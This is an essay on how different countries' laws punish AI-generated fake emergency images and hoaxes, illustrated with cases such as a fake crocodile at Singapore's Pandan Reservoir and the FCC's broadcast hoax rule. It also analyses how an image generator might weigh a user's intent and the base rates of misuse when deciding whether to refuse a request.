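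In North Bethesda, Maryland, a 27-year-old woman texted her husband that a man had forced his way in after she answered the door, and attached an AI-generated picture of a man lying on their couch under a blanket. Her husband called 911. Eight police cars responded, and officers found the couple on a couch with a phone on a tripod aimed at the front door. She told them it had been a prank, MyMCMedia (2025) reported. Police charged her with making a false statement concerning an emergency or crime and a false statement to police.

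Her husband made the emergency call, but he believed what he reported, so he lacked the knowledge that makes a false report a crime. She knew it was false but didn't make the call. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Criminal Law § 9-503* addresses this gap by covering anyone who makes a false report to an official or causes someone else to make one. Criminal law more generally treats a person who uses an unwitting helper as the one who committed the act. The false report was therefore legally hers if she caused it with the necessary state of mind.

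That last condition could be hard to meet. Section 9-503 requires that the person intend officials to investigate or act, and someone playing this prank may only want to film her husband's fright. The tripod doesn't prove she wanted police to respond, since the phone could have been there to film him coming home. A prosecutor would answer that a wife who tells her husband about an intruder can expect him to call the police. But expecting a result is not always the same as intending it, and the case could depend on that difference.

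The Maryland General Assembly's *Antiswatting Act of 2023* (2023) may be easier to use. Swatting is making a false report to send armed police to somebody's home, and the Act covers people who make or cause a false emergency report with reckless disregard of causing bodily harm. The first charge against the woman closely resembles the Act's official title, so police may well have used this law. Section 9-503 carries at most six months in jail and a $500 fine.

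Round Rock's police reminded residents that knowingly filing a false report is a crime. The teenagers filed nothing, but Texas law also applies to anyone who initiates or circulates a report of a fire, crime or other emergency, knowing it is false, if such a report would ordinarily bring out an emergency agency. The teenagers' messages to their parents could count.

A Florida case from March 2026 is simpler because the man showed the fake directly to an officer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1450* (2026), he approached a sheriff's deputy in a sporting-goods store and showed him a three-second AI video of people getting into the deputy's patrol car outside. The deputy reacted as though it were real. Surveillance footage showed that nobody had touched the car, and police later arrested the man in Puerto Rico.

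### Britain's separate offenses

Britain has one broad offense that requires intent to cause harm and several narrow ones that do not. The broad one is section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It applies to anyone who, without a reasonable excuse, sends a message they know to be false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine or both. In August 2024, a court in Derby jailed a man for three months for pretending in a TikTok livestream that far-right rioters were chasing him.

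The likely audience for a picture includes people who could foreseeably see a forwarded copy, so a sender can commit the offense even if he posted it only to friends. Someone who forwards another person's fake, knowing it to be false, can also commit the offense. Internet service providers do not count as senders. Recognized news publishers, licensed broadcasters and films shown in cinemas are exempt.

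The *Criminal Law Act 1977* covers bomb hoaxes and is much harsher, with a maximum sentence of seven years. It applies to anyone who communicates information they know or believe to be false, intending to make someone believe that a bomb "or other thing liable to explode or ignite" is present somewhere. It also covers leaving or mailing an object to make people think it will explode. The hoaxer doesn't have to intend harm or have a particular victim in mind. Britain made similar hoaxes about poisons and germs a crime in December 2001 through section 114 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, three years before the United States enacted section 1038.

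In England, *False alarms of fire*, section 49 of the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004, punishes anyone who knowingly gives a false alarm to the fire service or causes someone else to give one. The Act sets a maximum of 51 weeks in prison, but the actual limit is three months because the part of another law that would allow the longer sentence has never come into force. Scotland's equivalent also covers road accidents and emergencies "of another kind," according to the official notes to the Scottish Government's *Fire (Scotland) Act 2005* (2005). It is the only British law that could plainly cover a false report of a flood or landslide.

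### South Korea, Singapore and China

The charge in Daejeon, obstructing official duties by deception, came under Article 137 of South Korea's Criminal Act. The article does not list what the deception must be about, but Korean courts require that it lead an official into a wrong action. A fake that the searchers dismissed would not have been enough, and attempting the offense is not a crime.

Korean courts have sometimes acquitted people who lied on permit applications because officials could have caught the lie through ordinary checks. A defense lawyer in the wolf case might try the same argument, since security cameras covered the area around the zoo. It would probably fail because officials have time to examine a permit application, while a search team has good reason to act before checking when a dangerous animal is loose in a city.

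Singapore's law is the broadest. Section 14D of its Miscellaneous Offences (Public Order and Nuisance) Act makes it a crime to transmit a message that one knows to be false. The Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged For Communicating False Information* (2020) gives the maximum penalty as three years in prison, a fine of S$10,000 or both. It describes a 40-year-old charged over a post about Covid-19 restrictions in a Facebook group called "Taxiuncle." According to Legal Wires, the section extends to images, and a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that the message had a legitimate purpose related to public safety, national security or the investigation of crime. The message can be on any subject and need not be believable or cause harm, so on its face the section covers many practical jokes.

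A second Singaporean offense is narrower and carries a heavier penalty. Section 268A of the *Penal Code 1871* (Singapore Statutes Online) applies to people who knowingly give false information that something likely to cause injury or damage is present in a place. The penalty is up to seven years in prison and a fine of S$50,000. The section was presumably written with bombs in mind, but its wording arguably also covers dangerous animals, such as a crocodile.

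Article 291-1 of China's Criminal Law has two parts. The first, from December 2001, covers fake dangerous substances and invented terrorist threats, and carries up to five years in prison, or more if the consequences are serious. The second, added in 2015, fits fake emergency images better. It makes it a crime to invent and spread false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters or police matters online or through other media, or to spread such information knowing it is false, if doing so seriously disturbs social order. The maximum sentence is three years, or seven if the consequences are serious.

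Chinese police can punish lesser false alarms with up to ten days' detention, without a trial. They may have used this power in Qinghai province, where a man used AI to make a picture of himself in the Yellow River, as if attempting suicide, to frighten his wife. Police began a full-scale search and then detained him, according to the OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai*, which does not name the offense. If he sent the picture only to his wife, Article 291-1 would not fit well, because its second part covers falsehoods spread to the public.

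### A burning school under eight laws

The table compares eight of these offenses. In each, the offender must know that the message is false or be acting deceptively.

| Offense | Further intent | Must it be believable? | Subject | Audience | Must it have an effect? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1038 | To convey the false information | Yes, to a reasonable person | Listed federal crimes | Anyone | No | 5 years; 20 if serious injury results; life if death results |
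| Maryland, section 9-503 | That officials act on it | No | Crime or imminent public danger | An official, directly or through someone else | No | 6 months |
| England, false alarm of fire | None | No | Fire | The fire service, directly or through someone else | No | 3 months |
| Britain, section 179 | To cause non-trivial harm | No | Any | People likely to see it | No | 6 months |
| Britain, bomb hoax | That someone believe it | No | Bombs and things liable to explode or ignite | Anyone | No | 7 years |
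| South Korea, Article 137 | To deceive | In practice, since it must mislead | Any official duty | Officials | Yes, obstruction of their work | 5 years |
| Singapore, section 14D | None | No | Any | Anyone | No | 3 years |
| China, Article 291-1, second part | None | No | Dangers, epidemics, disasters, police matters | The public, online or through other media | Yes, serious disorder | 3 years; 7 if consequences are serious |

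On January 5, 2026, an AI-generated picture of Orlando West High School in Soweto, South Africa, on fire circulated in the area. A youngster allegedly sent it to the emergency services and falsely claimed the school was burning. Johannesburg crews went to the school and found no fire, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1605* (2026). Suppose the same thing happened in each of these countries, but the sender was an adult who had made the picture and knew it was false.

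English law covers this case most easily, because the sender knowingly gave a false alarm of fire to the fire service and the prosecution need prove nothing more. Maryland's section 9-503 also fits, because it is hard to explain why anyone would send firefighters a picture of a fire except to make them act. Texas would treat it more seriously than an ordinary false alarm, because a false report of an emergency at a public school was a felony there as of January 2024, according to FindLaw's *Texas Penal Code*.

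Singapore's section 14D would apply as soon as the message was sent, even if the fire service ignored it. In South Korea, the crew's wasted trip would probably count as obstruction. China's law covers the subject, and the picture did circulate, but one visit to a school might not amount to serious disorder. Police there could still detain the sender for a few days.

Section 1038 probably doesn't cover the picture, because a burning roof on its own indicates only a fire. The explosives chapter on the statute's list includes some kinds of arson, so the picture would qualify if it indicated that somebody had set the fire. Britain's bomb-hoax offense doesn't apply either, because the sender claimed that a building was burning, not that there was a bomb. Section 179 depends on what the sender wanted, so a person who hoped to terrify the pupils' parents could be guilty, while one who wanted to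 watch fire engines arrive probably would not be.

The two harshest laws in the table do not cover a false report of a school fire because legislators wrote them for terrorism. Yet a false fire report can empty a building and tie up a crew as effectively as a false bomb report. If a company based its AI's refusal rules on section 1038, the AI would refuse to draw the aftermath of a bombing but would draw a collapsed dam.

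The results change if the sender shared the picture only with classmates, and one of them believed it and passed it to the fire service. That is closer to what seems to have happened in Daejeon. He would still have committed the offense in Singapore. In England, the prosecutor would have to prove that he knowingly caused the alarm, which is difficult if he thought his friends would laugh. The Maryland case would be even weaker, because the law there requires that he intended officials to act.

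### Making the picture and nothing more

All eight offenses punish conveying a falsehood, so none would apply if the picture had never left the maker's phone. Some of them also require a result.

Section 1038 comes closest to covering the maker, since it begins with "any conduct." Read literally, those words could include typing a request into an image generator with a plan to send the result. But the judges in the Keyser and El Cajon cases told jurors that the defendant must have conveyed the information. In the 2001 debate, Jackson Lee gave two Maryland juveniles as an example of people whom a federal hoax law should not cover. They had put powder in an envelope but never mailed it, and police arrested them after somebody else found the envelope and reported it.

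China's top court went slightly further in a 2013 interpretation of the first part of Article 291-1, holding that a person who invents terrorist information commits the offense by spreading it or by allowing it to spread. Someone who left a fake where others were bound to find it could therefore be guilty without sending it to anyone, but only if the information spread.

Some laws punish people just for making an image. Many countries ban making sexual images of children, and in 2025 Britain's Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Those images wrong the person they depict, whether or not anyone mistakes them for real. A fake picture of a burning school wrongs nobody until someone believes it, which is probably why no legislature in these five countries seems to have banned making one.

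Forgery comes closest to an exception. Under England's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a person commits a crime by making a false document with the intention that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another's prejudice. The crime is complete once the document exists, and the maximum sentence is ten years. The Act defines documents to include information recorded on a disc or other device, and prejudice to include misleading a person who is carrying out a duty, such as a fire officer.

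Prosecutors do not seem to have tried this with a fake news photograph. They would have to prove that the file was false in one of the ways the Act lists, such as by misstating when or where it was made. They would also have to prove what the maker intended when making it.

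## How much does intent matter, and can a model judge it?

A prosecutor who tried the forgery charge would have to show what the maker intended when making the picture. An image generator must decide at that same moment whether to make it, with far less evidence.

### Five states of mind

The mental element of a crime is what the offender must have known, intended or disregarded. Hoax laws differ in how much they require, and those that require more let more people avoid conviction.

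Carelessness is the lowest level of fault. A careless person misses a risk that a sensible person would have noticed, so a law against careless false alarms would excuse only people who had taken reasonable care. American courts apply a similar standard in some civil cases, such as when a private person sues for defamation, but criminal laws on false alarms rarely do. In July 2026, a picture that a student had made with AI seemed to show a crocodile inside a flooded school in Chonburi, Thailand. A local foundation shared it online after a member of the public sent it in for checking, and officials rushed to inspect the school, according to Khaosod English's *Student admits creating AI crocodile photo that sparked school panic* (2026). If the foundation posted the picture without checking it, a carelessness rule could make the foundation an offender alongside the student.

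Recklessness means acting despite being aware of a serious risk of harm. People who did not see the danger are not reckless, even if nearly everyone else would have seen it. Maryland's swatting law uses this standard.

Some laws apply only if the sender knew that the message was false. Examples are England's offense of giving a false alarm of fire and Singapore's section 14D. These laws excuse anyone who believed the message, however foolishly, but not someone who sent it as a joke.

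A joker may avoid liability if the law requires an intention to deceive, because people who expect their audience to see the joke do not want anyone to believe it. Britain's bomb-hoax offense requires this intention. The man in Qinghai who faked a suicide attempt to frighten his wife presumably intended to deceive, although he may have meant to deceive only her, not the police.

Intending harm is the highest level, and Britain's section 179 requires it. It excuses the prankster who wants people fooled but not hurt.

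These levels cannot be strictly ranked, because they concern different facts. A swatter knows that the report is false, is aware that armed officers may hurt someone, and may want only a laugh. The level that matters most also depends on the kind of hoax. When someone phones in a false report of a fire, whether the caller knew it was false separates the liar from the mistaken witness. People who make fake emergency images all know that the scene did not happen, so the distinction between them is whether they expected or wanted other people to believe it.

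### Why recklessness protects honest speakers

The best-known American argument for requiring at least recklessness comes from a case about threats. Billy Raymond Counterman was sentenced to four and a half years in prison for stalking after he sent a Colorado singer he had never met hundreds of Facebook messages that frightened her. Colorado's courts had asked whether a reasonable person would regard the messages as threats. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was the wrong test, according to Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*.

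Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion accepted that the Constitution does not protect true threats, but she was concerned about the chilling effect on people whose words are not threats. A speaker cannot always tell how a message will sound to a stranger. He may worry that he has misjudged it, that a court will, or that he will have to pay for a lawyer even if he wins. Requiring proof of what he was aware of gives him a margin for error.

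That margin means some people who terrify others will go unpunished. Kagan could have widened it by requiring proof that the speaker knew the words were threatening or wanted them to be. She required only recklessness, which here means that the speaker is aware that others could regard the statements as threatening violence and delivers them anyway. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* quotes her conclusion that this "offers enough breathing space for protected speech" without giving up too much enforcement. She also thought a reckless speaker was blameworthy enough to punish, because recklessness involves a "deliberate decision to endanger another," a phrase quoted in LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024). The Court sent the case back to Colorado.

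Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and accused the majority of relying on a "single, cherry-picked strand of doctrine," according to MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado*. The majority had borrowed from the defamation rule for public officials, and she pointed out that private people can recover damages for defamation under an objective standard. Her argument is strong in an emergency, because a fire crew sent to a school that isn't burning loses the same hour whether or not the sender saw the risk.

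*Counterman* is about threats, and the Court did not decide whether the same minimum mental state applies to hoaxes. A defendant could argue that it should. Section 1038, the federal hoax statute, uses a reasonable-person test for whether a message is believable, and the Court rejected that kind of test for threats. Prosecutors would answer that the statute already requires an intent to convey false information, so it does not punish honest mistakes. That answer is good for phone calls but weaker for pictures, because a satirist who makes an absurd fake intends to convey something false as much as a hoaxer does.

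### The crocodile in Pandan Reservoir

A Singapore court dealt with these distinctions in a case that ended on December 3, 2026. Ye Lin, a 30-year-old from Myanmar, worked as a landscaper for a contractor of PUB, Singapore's national water agency. On August 20 he photographed the water at Pandan Reservoir, used Google's Gemini to add a crocodile, and told a colleague he had seen one there. The claim was plausible because crocodiles sometimes appear in Singapore's waters.

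The picture then reached Ye Lin's supervisor, who worried about people using the water and forwarded it to a phone group that included PUB staff, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *【真假之外】AI造图只为好玩？* (2026). PUB heard of the sighting at about 3 p.m. It sent an employee to look and alerted the National Parks Board, which hired a specialist to track the animal. The agencies told the national rowing and canoeing bodies to stop all activities, and workers put up warning signs around the reservoir, as Lim reported in *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting* (2026).

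Ye Lin used the AI tool a second time to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. The press accounts do not report what he asked for or what the tool produced.

The search found nothing, and checks for signs of AI in the image were inconclusive. On August 21 Ye Lin deleted the picture and his Gemini history from his phone, according to the charge sheets described in Tan's *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir* (2026). He admitted that the picture was fake only after a PUB employee found screenshots of the chat that he had forgotten to delete. PUB called off the search and went to the police the same day. Rowers and canoeists returned on August 22, after two days off the water, and police arrested Ye Lin.

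Prosecutors charged him on September 29 with transmitting a false message under section 14D and with obstructing the course of justice by deleting the evidence. He told the court through an interpreter that he intended to plead guilty and would not hire a lawyer. He pleaded guilty on November 25 and asked for a fine, saying he supported his mother and wanted to go on working in Singapore, according to Life.ru's *Искали всем городом* (2026), a Russian summary of local court reporting. At the same hearing, prosecutors asked for six to seven weeks in prison, according to RIA Novosti's *Мужчина признал вину в передаче ИИ-фото крокодила в Сингапуре* (2026).

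The man was sentenced to five weeks in jail. The judge took the obstruction charge into account, according to Chua (2026), in *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image*. The sentence was far below the three-year maximum for the false message alone.

### Why "for amusement" did not excuse him

Ye Lin told the court that he made the picture for his own amusement and had not expected it to cause so much trouble. Both statements may well be true, but neither was a defense, because section 14D requires only that he knew the message was false when he sent it. A director at OTP Law made the same point to Lianhe Zaobao, adding that the law has no separate standard for fakes made with AI.

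Amusement is a motive, and it is compatible with almost any state of mind. People lie to their friends for fun, intending to be believed, and the fun often depends on it. So a person who says "I was only joking" may mean that he expected his audience to see through the picture, or that he enjoyed fooling them. Only the first would be a defense under a law that requires an intention to deceive.

Ye Lin's conduct points to the second. He described the crocodile as something he had seen. When his supervisor doubted him, he could have ended the joke with one sentence, but he went back to Gemini for support. By then he was dealing with someone responsible for work at the site, so he would probably have had trouble denying recklessness too. He might have escaped liability under section 179, since nothing in the reports suggests that he wanted anyone hurt.

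His conviction also shows that Singapore's offense is wider than the government's short description of it. A member of parliament asked about the case on September 9. In his reply, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026), home affairs minister K. Shanmugam warned that people may commit an offense if they knowingly circulate false information intending to cause alarm, or if they give false information to the authorities. By his own account, Ye Lin did neither. He sent a picture to a colleague, and other people took it to the authorities.

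His motive may have helped him at sentencing, since he received a lighter sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The press reports do not give the judge's reasons, though, and his guilty plea could equally explain it. Penalties for similar pictures differ widely. In An Giang, Vietnam, a woman used AI to add a crocodile to a picture of a local canal and reported it to the authorities herself, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026), another machine-written summary. She seems more blameworthy than Ye Lin because she addressed officials directly, yet she paid a fine of 7.5 million dong, a little under $300.

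### What a model can see

The landscaper in Singapore, the student in Thailand and the woman in Vietnam all wanted roughly the same picture. An image generator would have had little chance of predicting from their requests which one would go to the authorities in person.

Ye Lin may not have planned to deceive anyone when he first asked Gemini for a picture of a crocodile. Someone can make a picture idly, show it to a friend, and decide to keep up the story only when the friend believes it. Criminal courts generally consider what the accused had in mind at the time of the forbidden act, which for a hoax is usually sending it. A model has to act earlier, when the user asks for the picture and may not yet intend to deceive anyone.

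A model does have some evidence of intent, starting with the words of the request. A user who asks for a picture "that will make my town think the dam has burst" has stated an intent to deceive. Few hoaxers write this way, since they only need to describe the picture they want. Suspicious words often come from harmless people. A father who asks for "a prank photo" of a crocodile in the paddling pool is being more open about his purpose than most users, and a filmmaker may ask for shaky, badly lit phone footage because the script calls for it.

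An uploaded photograph of a real place is stronger evidence of intent, because it sets the fake somewhere local people would recognize. Both Ye Lin and the man in Daejeon started from a photograph of the actual site. But editing one's own photographs is a common use of these tools. An engineer might upload a picture of a riverside street to show residents what a flood would look like. A careful hoaxer can also avoid the upload by naming a famous landmark, which the model may already be able to draw.

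Requests to remove signs of fakery look more suspicious, but some are routine. Anyone who cares about a picture's quality may ask a model to match the shadows or fix waxy skin and garbled lettering. A request to remove an AI label is harder to explain innocently, although a designer may want a clean image for a film poster or book cover. A hoaxer who expects a refusal can crop the label off without asking, so the absence of such a request is weak evidence of good faith.

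Follow-up questions can reveal more than the original request. A user who has just generated a crocodile and now wants help persuading someone that it is real has shown an intention to deceive, or something very close to it. In the Pandan case, such a request was probably the best evidence Gemini had. It came after the first picture was already circulating, but a refusal then might still have denied Ye Lin his proof. A model can still misread these questions. "Would people believe this?" might come from a novelist or a hobbyist proud of the image, and "How can I tell whether this is real?" might come from the supervisor. A user can also ask a different chatbot, or never ask at all.

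Finally, the user may state a purpose, unprompted or when the model asks. A bad purpose is worth believing, since people seldom invent one that would get them refused. A good purpose is easy to make up, and hoaxers will learn which ones work. It is still some evidence when it comes with details that affect the picture, such as the camera angle a safety drill needs. "For fun" helps least, because it can be true of both hoaxers and harmless users.

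### A thousand requests for a ruined bridge

Because the evidence is weak, the result depends heavily on how many of the people asking are hoaxers. Suppose 1,000 people ask an image generator for a realistic picture of a named bridge in ruins. They include game designers, disaster-film fans, students, novelists, campaigners for better maintenance, and a few people who will present the picture as news. The numbers here are illustrative, as companies do not seem to have published real ones.

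If five of the 1,000 are hoaxers, a model that refuses everyone stops all five and turns away 995 honest users, or 199 for each hoaxer. If the hoaxers can easily use another generator, refusing everyone will prevent fewer than five fakes, and the ratio will be worse.

Suppose the model refuses only requests with a warning sign, such as an upload of the real bridge combined with an instruction to make the result look like a witness's phone photo. Assume that four out of five hoaxers show the sign, and only 5% of honest users do. The evidence above is unlikely to provide a sign this accurate. The model then refuses four of the five hoaxers and about 50 honest users, so only about 7% of the people it refuses are hoaxers.

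If a model refuses everyone who shows a given sign of a hoax, the number of honest users it refuses per hoaxer it stops is (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *h*). Here *p* is the share of hoaxers among the people asking, *f* is the share of honest users who show the sign, and *h* is the share of hoaxers who do. When hoaxers are rare, this ratio is large even if the sign is a good one.

| Hoaxers per 1,000 requests | Honest users refused per hoaxer stopped, if the model refuses everyone | The same, if it refuses only requests with the sign |
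|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 62 |
| 5 | 199 | 12 |
| 50 | 19 | 1.2 |

The last row might describe the hours after an earthquake near the bridge, when a picture of the ruins would be most useful to a hoaxer and people planning films would be asking at their usual rate. The sign would be the same as on a quiet day, but a refusal based on it would be right nearly half the time. News about the place can therefore be more useful to a model than another clue about the user's character.

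A good sign also tends to become less reliable over time, because hoaxers have a reason to learn what triggers a refusal and avoid it, while honest users don't know to. If only one hoaxer in five still showed the sign, the middle figure would rise from 12 honest users to 50.

Under the rule in the middle row, 12 innocent people are refused for each guilty one, a ratio no criminal court could accept. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. The rule is defensible only because losing a picture is much less serious than going to prison.

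### Imagining everyone who might ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to think and behave, suggests a way to decide how to respond without knowing the sender's intent. Since Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, it can imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and ask which way of responding would be best across all of them.

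In the bridge example, a model using this method would imagine a thousand people sending the same message in the same setting. For each possible response, such as a photorealistic picture, a labeled one, a painting or a refusal, it would estimate how much the response would help honest users and how hoaxers would use it. It would then give the response with the best overall result, regardless of who was actually asking.

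Whether a model should help depends on the possible harm and benefits as well as on how many requesters mean harm. In Anthropic's view, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one requester in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse them. Others are fine even if most requesters have bad intentions, because the tasks can do little damage or have high benefits. Instructions for making a biological weapon belong in the first group. A fake picture of a ruined bridge falls in between, so the share of requesters who mean harm matters a lot.

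This method accounts for intent by considering what share of the people who might send a request would be planning a hoax. The details of the request change who those people are likely to be. People who ask for a picture of any ruined bridge are different from people who upload this morning's photograph of a bridge that trains are about to cross and ask for damage to be added. A stated reason can make a hoax seem more or less likely, even if Claude cannot check it.

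Google's Gemini does not follow Anthropic's document, but the document's method can still be applied to the Pandan case. Most people who would upload a picture of a reservoir and ask for a crocodile are having fun, so the best single response is probably to make the picture in some form. The people who come back for help convincing a doubter that the animal is real are a much smaller group, and far fewer of them are innocent. Under this method, Gemini would probably have made Ye Lin's first picture and refused his second request.

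This method relies on the model imagining who might be asking, and it may imagine wrongly. A model may picture too many hoaxers because news reports and its safety training are full of them, or too few because nearly every conversation it sees is harmless. Anthropic warns against the first error, listing the assumption of bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an over-cautious model. The company that runs a generator could do better by measuring how often particular kinds of request lead to trouble, since it may hold the logs and hear from the police.

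### Is it fair to treat a person as a statistic?

An engineer who wants a picture of the ruined bridge for a safety lecture has done nothing wrong. If the model refuses, it is judging the engineer by what a few other people might do, and the engineer could not have changed the result by being honest.

The same discomfort arises in law. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with a thousand spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, and a civil court normally needs only to find a claim more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to make a spectator pay on those numbers alone, because they include nothing specific to him.

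The reply is that refusing a request is not a ruling against the person who made it. The spectator in Cohen's example would lose a lawsuit and be officially treated as a cheat. The engineer only goes without a generated picture, and can still draw one, hire an illustrator or ask for a different style. Societies accept many rules that restrict people without accusing them. British shops, for example, limit how many packs of paracetamol they sell at once to prevent overdoses, and a customer with a headache does not take this as an accusation.

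A model also can't make a truly individual judgment. To decide whether this engineer was honest, it would have to rely on word choice, tone and a stated purpose that it could not check. That would still be a statistical guess, based on a smaller and vaguer group, and it might disadvantage people who write clumsily or in a second language. Considering everyone who might send the same request at least makes the guess explicit, and it often helps the individual. Most people who ask for a crocodile in a reservoir are harmless, so a model using this method will usually fulfil the request.

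One limit of this reply is that shoppers share the inconvenience of the paracetamol rule fairly evenly, while the same disaster-film makers and safety trainers may be refused week after week, with no judge to appeal to. The reply also fails if the refusal reads like an accusation. A model that tells the engineer it will not help with a hoax is treating an estimate about a thousand people as a judgment about the engineer.

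Closing an account is different, because it singles out one person, who may lose years of stored work. The company also has more evidence by then, including what the person asked for over time and sometimes a police report about what he did with it. It can therefore require evidence about that user, as a court would, with recklessness as a sensible minimum. Ye Lin's second conversation with Gemini would probably have met that standard, but his first would not have.

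## When is harm foreseeable, and what does a disclaimer change?

A model has little evidence of what a user intends, but the request often shows what the finished picture would lead people to do. The American broadcast hoax rule also depends largely on foreseeable effects. It bans radio and television stations from airing certain false reports if they could expect serious harm to follow, and it protects stations that make clear that a program is fiction. Breyer cited the rule in *Alvarez* as an example of a properly limited law against lies.

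### The panic that mostly didn't happen

On October 30, 1938, CBS radio broadcast an adaptation of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, directed by and starring 23-year-old Orson Welles. It opened as a program of dance music. Actors playing newsreaders then broke in with bulletins about explosions on Mars, and soon about Martians destroying New Jersey. Newspapers reported nationwide terror, and people have told the story that way ever since.

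Historians now think newspapers inflated a small number of anecdotes. Media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue in Bunk's *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* that the papers had a motive to make radio look irresponsible because it had been taking their advertising. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, only 2 percent of respondents in one ratings survey were listening to Welles. A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters about the show for a book reviewed in Reason's *Fake News and False Memories*. He found six from people who had fled their homes and at least thirteen from people who had been ready to. The letters probably undercount people who ran into the street, since some may have been too embarrassed to write. But a mass flight would have caused injuries, and W. Joseph Campbell noted in the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* that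 newspapers reported no deaths or serious injuries.

The *War of the Worlds* broadcast took up some police forces' time. *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"* (Potter, 2003), which draws on letters at the National Archives, cites a complaint from Trenton's city manager that the show had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. Calls to the police jumped in only a few places, according to Socolow's *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*. Most of the callers presumably wanted to know whether the story was true. A fake can therefore tie up emergency services even if hardly anybody panics.

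Some frightened listeners said afterwards that they had believed the broadcast because they had grown used to real bulletins interrupting programs during the Munich crisis a few weeks earlier, they knew the towns the actors named, and the speakers sounded like professors and officials.

### The hoaxes of 1989 to 1991

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, long handled hoaxes under each station's general duty to serve the public interest. It could send a letter of admonition or take away the license. It refused to renew the license of a station that had, among other things, staged the kidnapping of its own disc jockey. The station had refused a police request to call off the hoax, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991).

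Then several stations fooled people in quick succession. Presenters at one claimed they had been taken hostage, and another reported that a trash dump had erupted like a volcano. Both times, listeners called for help and emergency teams went out, as the broadcasting lawyer David Oxenford (2026) recounts in *With April Fools Day Almost Upon Us, Broadcasters Beware*.

In June 1990, two morning hosts at KROQ, a station in Pasadena, California, invited listeners to confess their crimes on air. A friend of theirs called in as an anonymous listener and falsely confessed to murdering his girlfriend. The police opened a long and costly homicide investigation. The hosts hid the truth from their managers until April 1991. The station then suspended them and arranged for them to repay the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department. The only penalty in the FCC's *Inquiry into Broadcast of Hoax Murder Confession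 over Station KROQ-FM* (1991) was an admonition.

During the Gulf War, a St. Louis disc jockey announced that the United States was under nuclear attack, over a tone like the one used for emergency alerts, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The FCC could fine the station $25,000 only because a separate law bans false distress signals. For other hoaxes, the FCC wanted a penalty between sending a letter and taking away a license, so it proposed a rule in 1991 and adopted one in 1992.

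### What the rule requires

*Broadcast hoaxes* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) prohibits a station from airing false information about a crime or catastrophe only if the station knows the information is false, substantial public harm is foreseeable, and the broadcast directly causes such harm.

The rule defines a catastrophe as an actual or imminent disaster that involves a violent or sudden event affecting the public. This definition covers floods, earthquakes and collapsed bridges, which the federal hoax statute leaves out. A wolf at a road junction may not qualify.

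Knowledge that a story is false is fairly easy to prove, because the FCC holds stations accountable for what their employees do. But dramatists also know their stories are false, so foreseeability has to distinguish them from hoaxers.

The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992), the order adopting the rule, treats harm as foreseeable only if the station "could expect with a significant degree of certainty" that it would occur. The 1991 draft covered harm that a broadcast "could" cause, and the final rule changed "could" to "will." Stations may also assume that the public will behave rationally, so a station would not be responsible for a listener who shot at a water tower he mistook for a Martian. This assumption protects hoaxers less than it seems to, because it is rational for someone to call the police about a reported shooting and for an officer to investigate.

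The FCC thought a broadcast's content was the best guide to whether harm was foreseeable, so a station was less likely to break the rule the more absurd its story was. The draft had suggested that airing a hoax on a date such as April Fools' Day or Halloween could show that harm was unforeseeable, but the final order does not accept the date as an excuse for a very realistic hoax.

Finally, the harm must actually happen, and it must begin during the broadcast or shortly afterwards. It can be damage to property or to public health or safety, or the diversion of police and other safety services from their duties. A few questions to the police are not enough. In 1991 the FCC asked whether it should also punish a grossly irresponsible broadcast that hurt nobody, and decided that "the mere threat of harm is not sufficient."

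Foreseeability is the only one of the three conditions that can help a model judge a request. No harm has happened yet, and nearly everyone who asks for a fake knows the scene is false, so that knowledge doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Why the FCC kept it narrow

CBS, NBC, National Public Radio, the broadcasters' trade association and a law firm opposed any rule. They argued that harmful hoaxes were rare and that vague words such as "foreseeability" would scare stations away from drama. The FCC responded by limiting the rule to crimes and catastrophes, the scope CBS and National Public Radio had preferred if there had to be a rule. It said it had no interest in harmless pranks, such as one station's April Fools' claim that a local football star had been traded. Commissioner James Quello wanted to be sure that a station could still broadcast *The War of the Worlds*.

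Fines under the rule seem to be rare. Oxenford's examples are two hoaxes that predate the rule, and he names no station that has paid a fine since. His warning was more urgent than usual in 2026 because the FCC's chairman had told stations that hoaxes could endanger their license renewals. Some of the chairman's warnings concerned broadcasts that the rule, as lawyers traditionally read it, does not cover. A regulator can therefore frighten stations by talking loosely about even a narrow rule.

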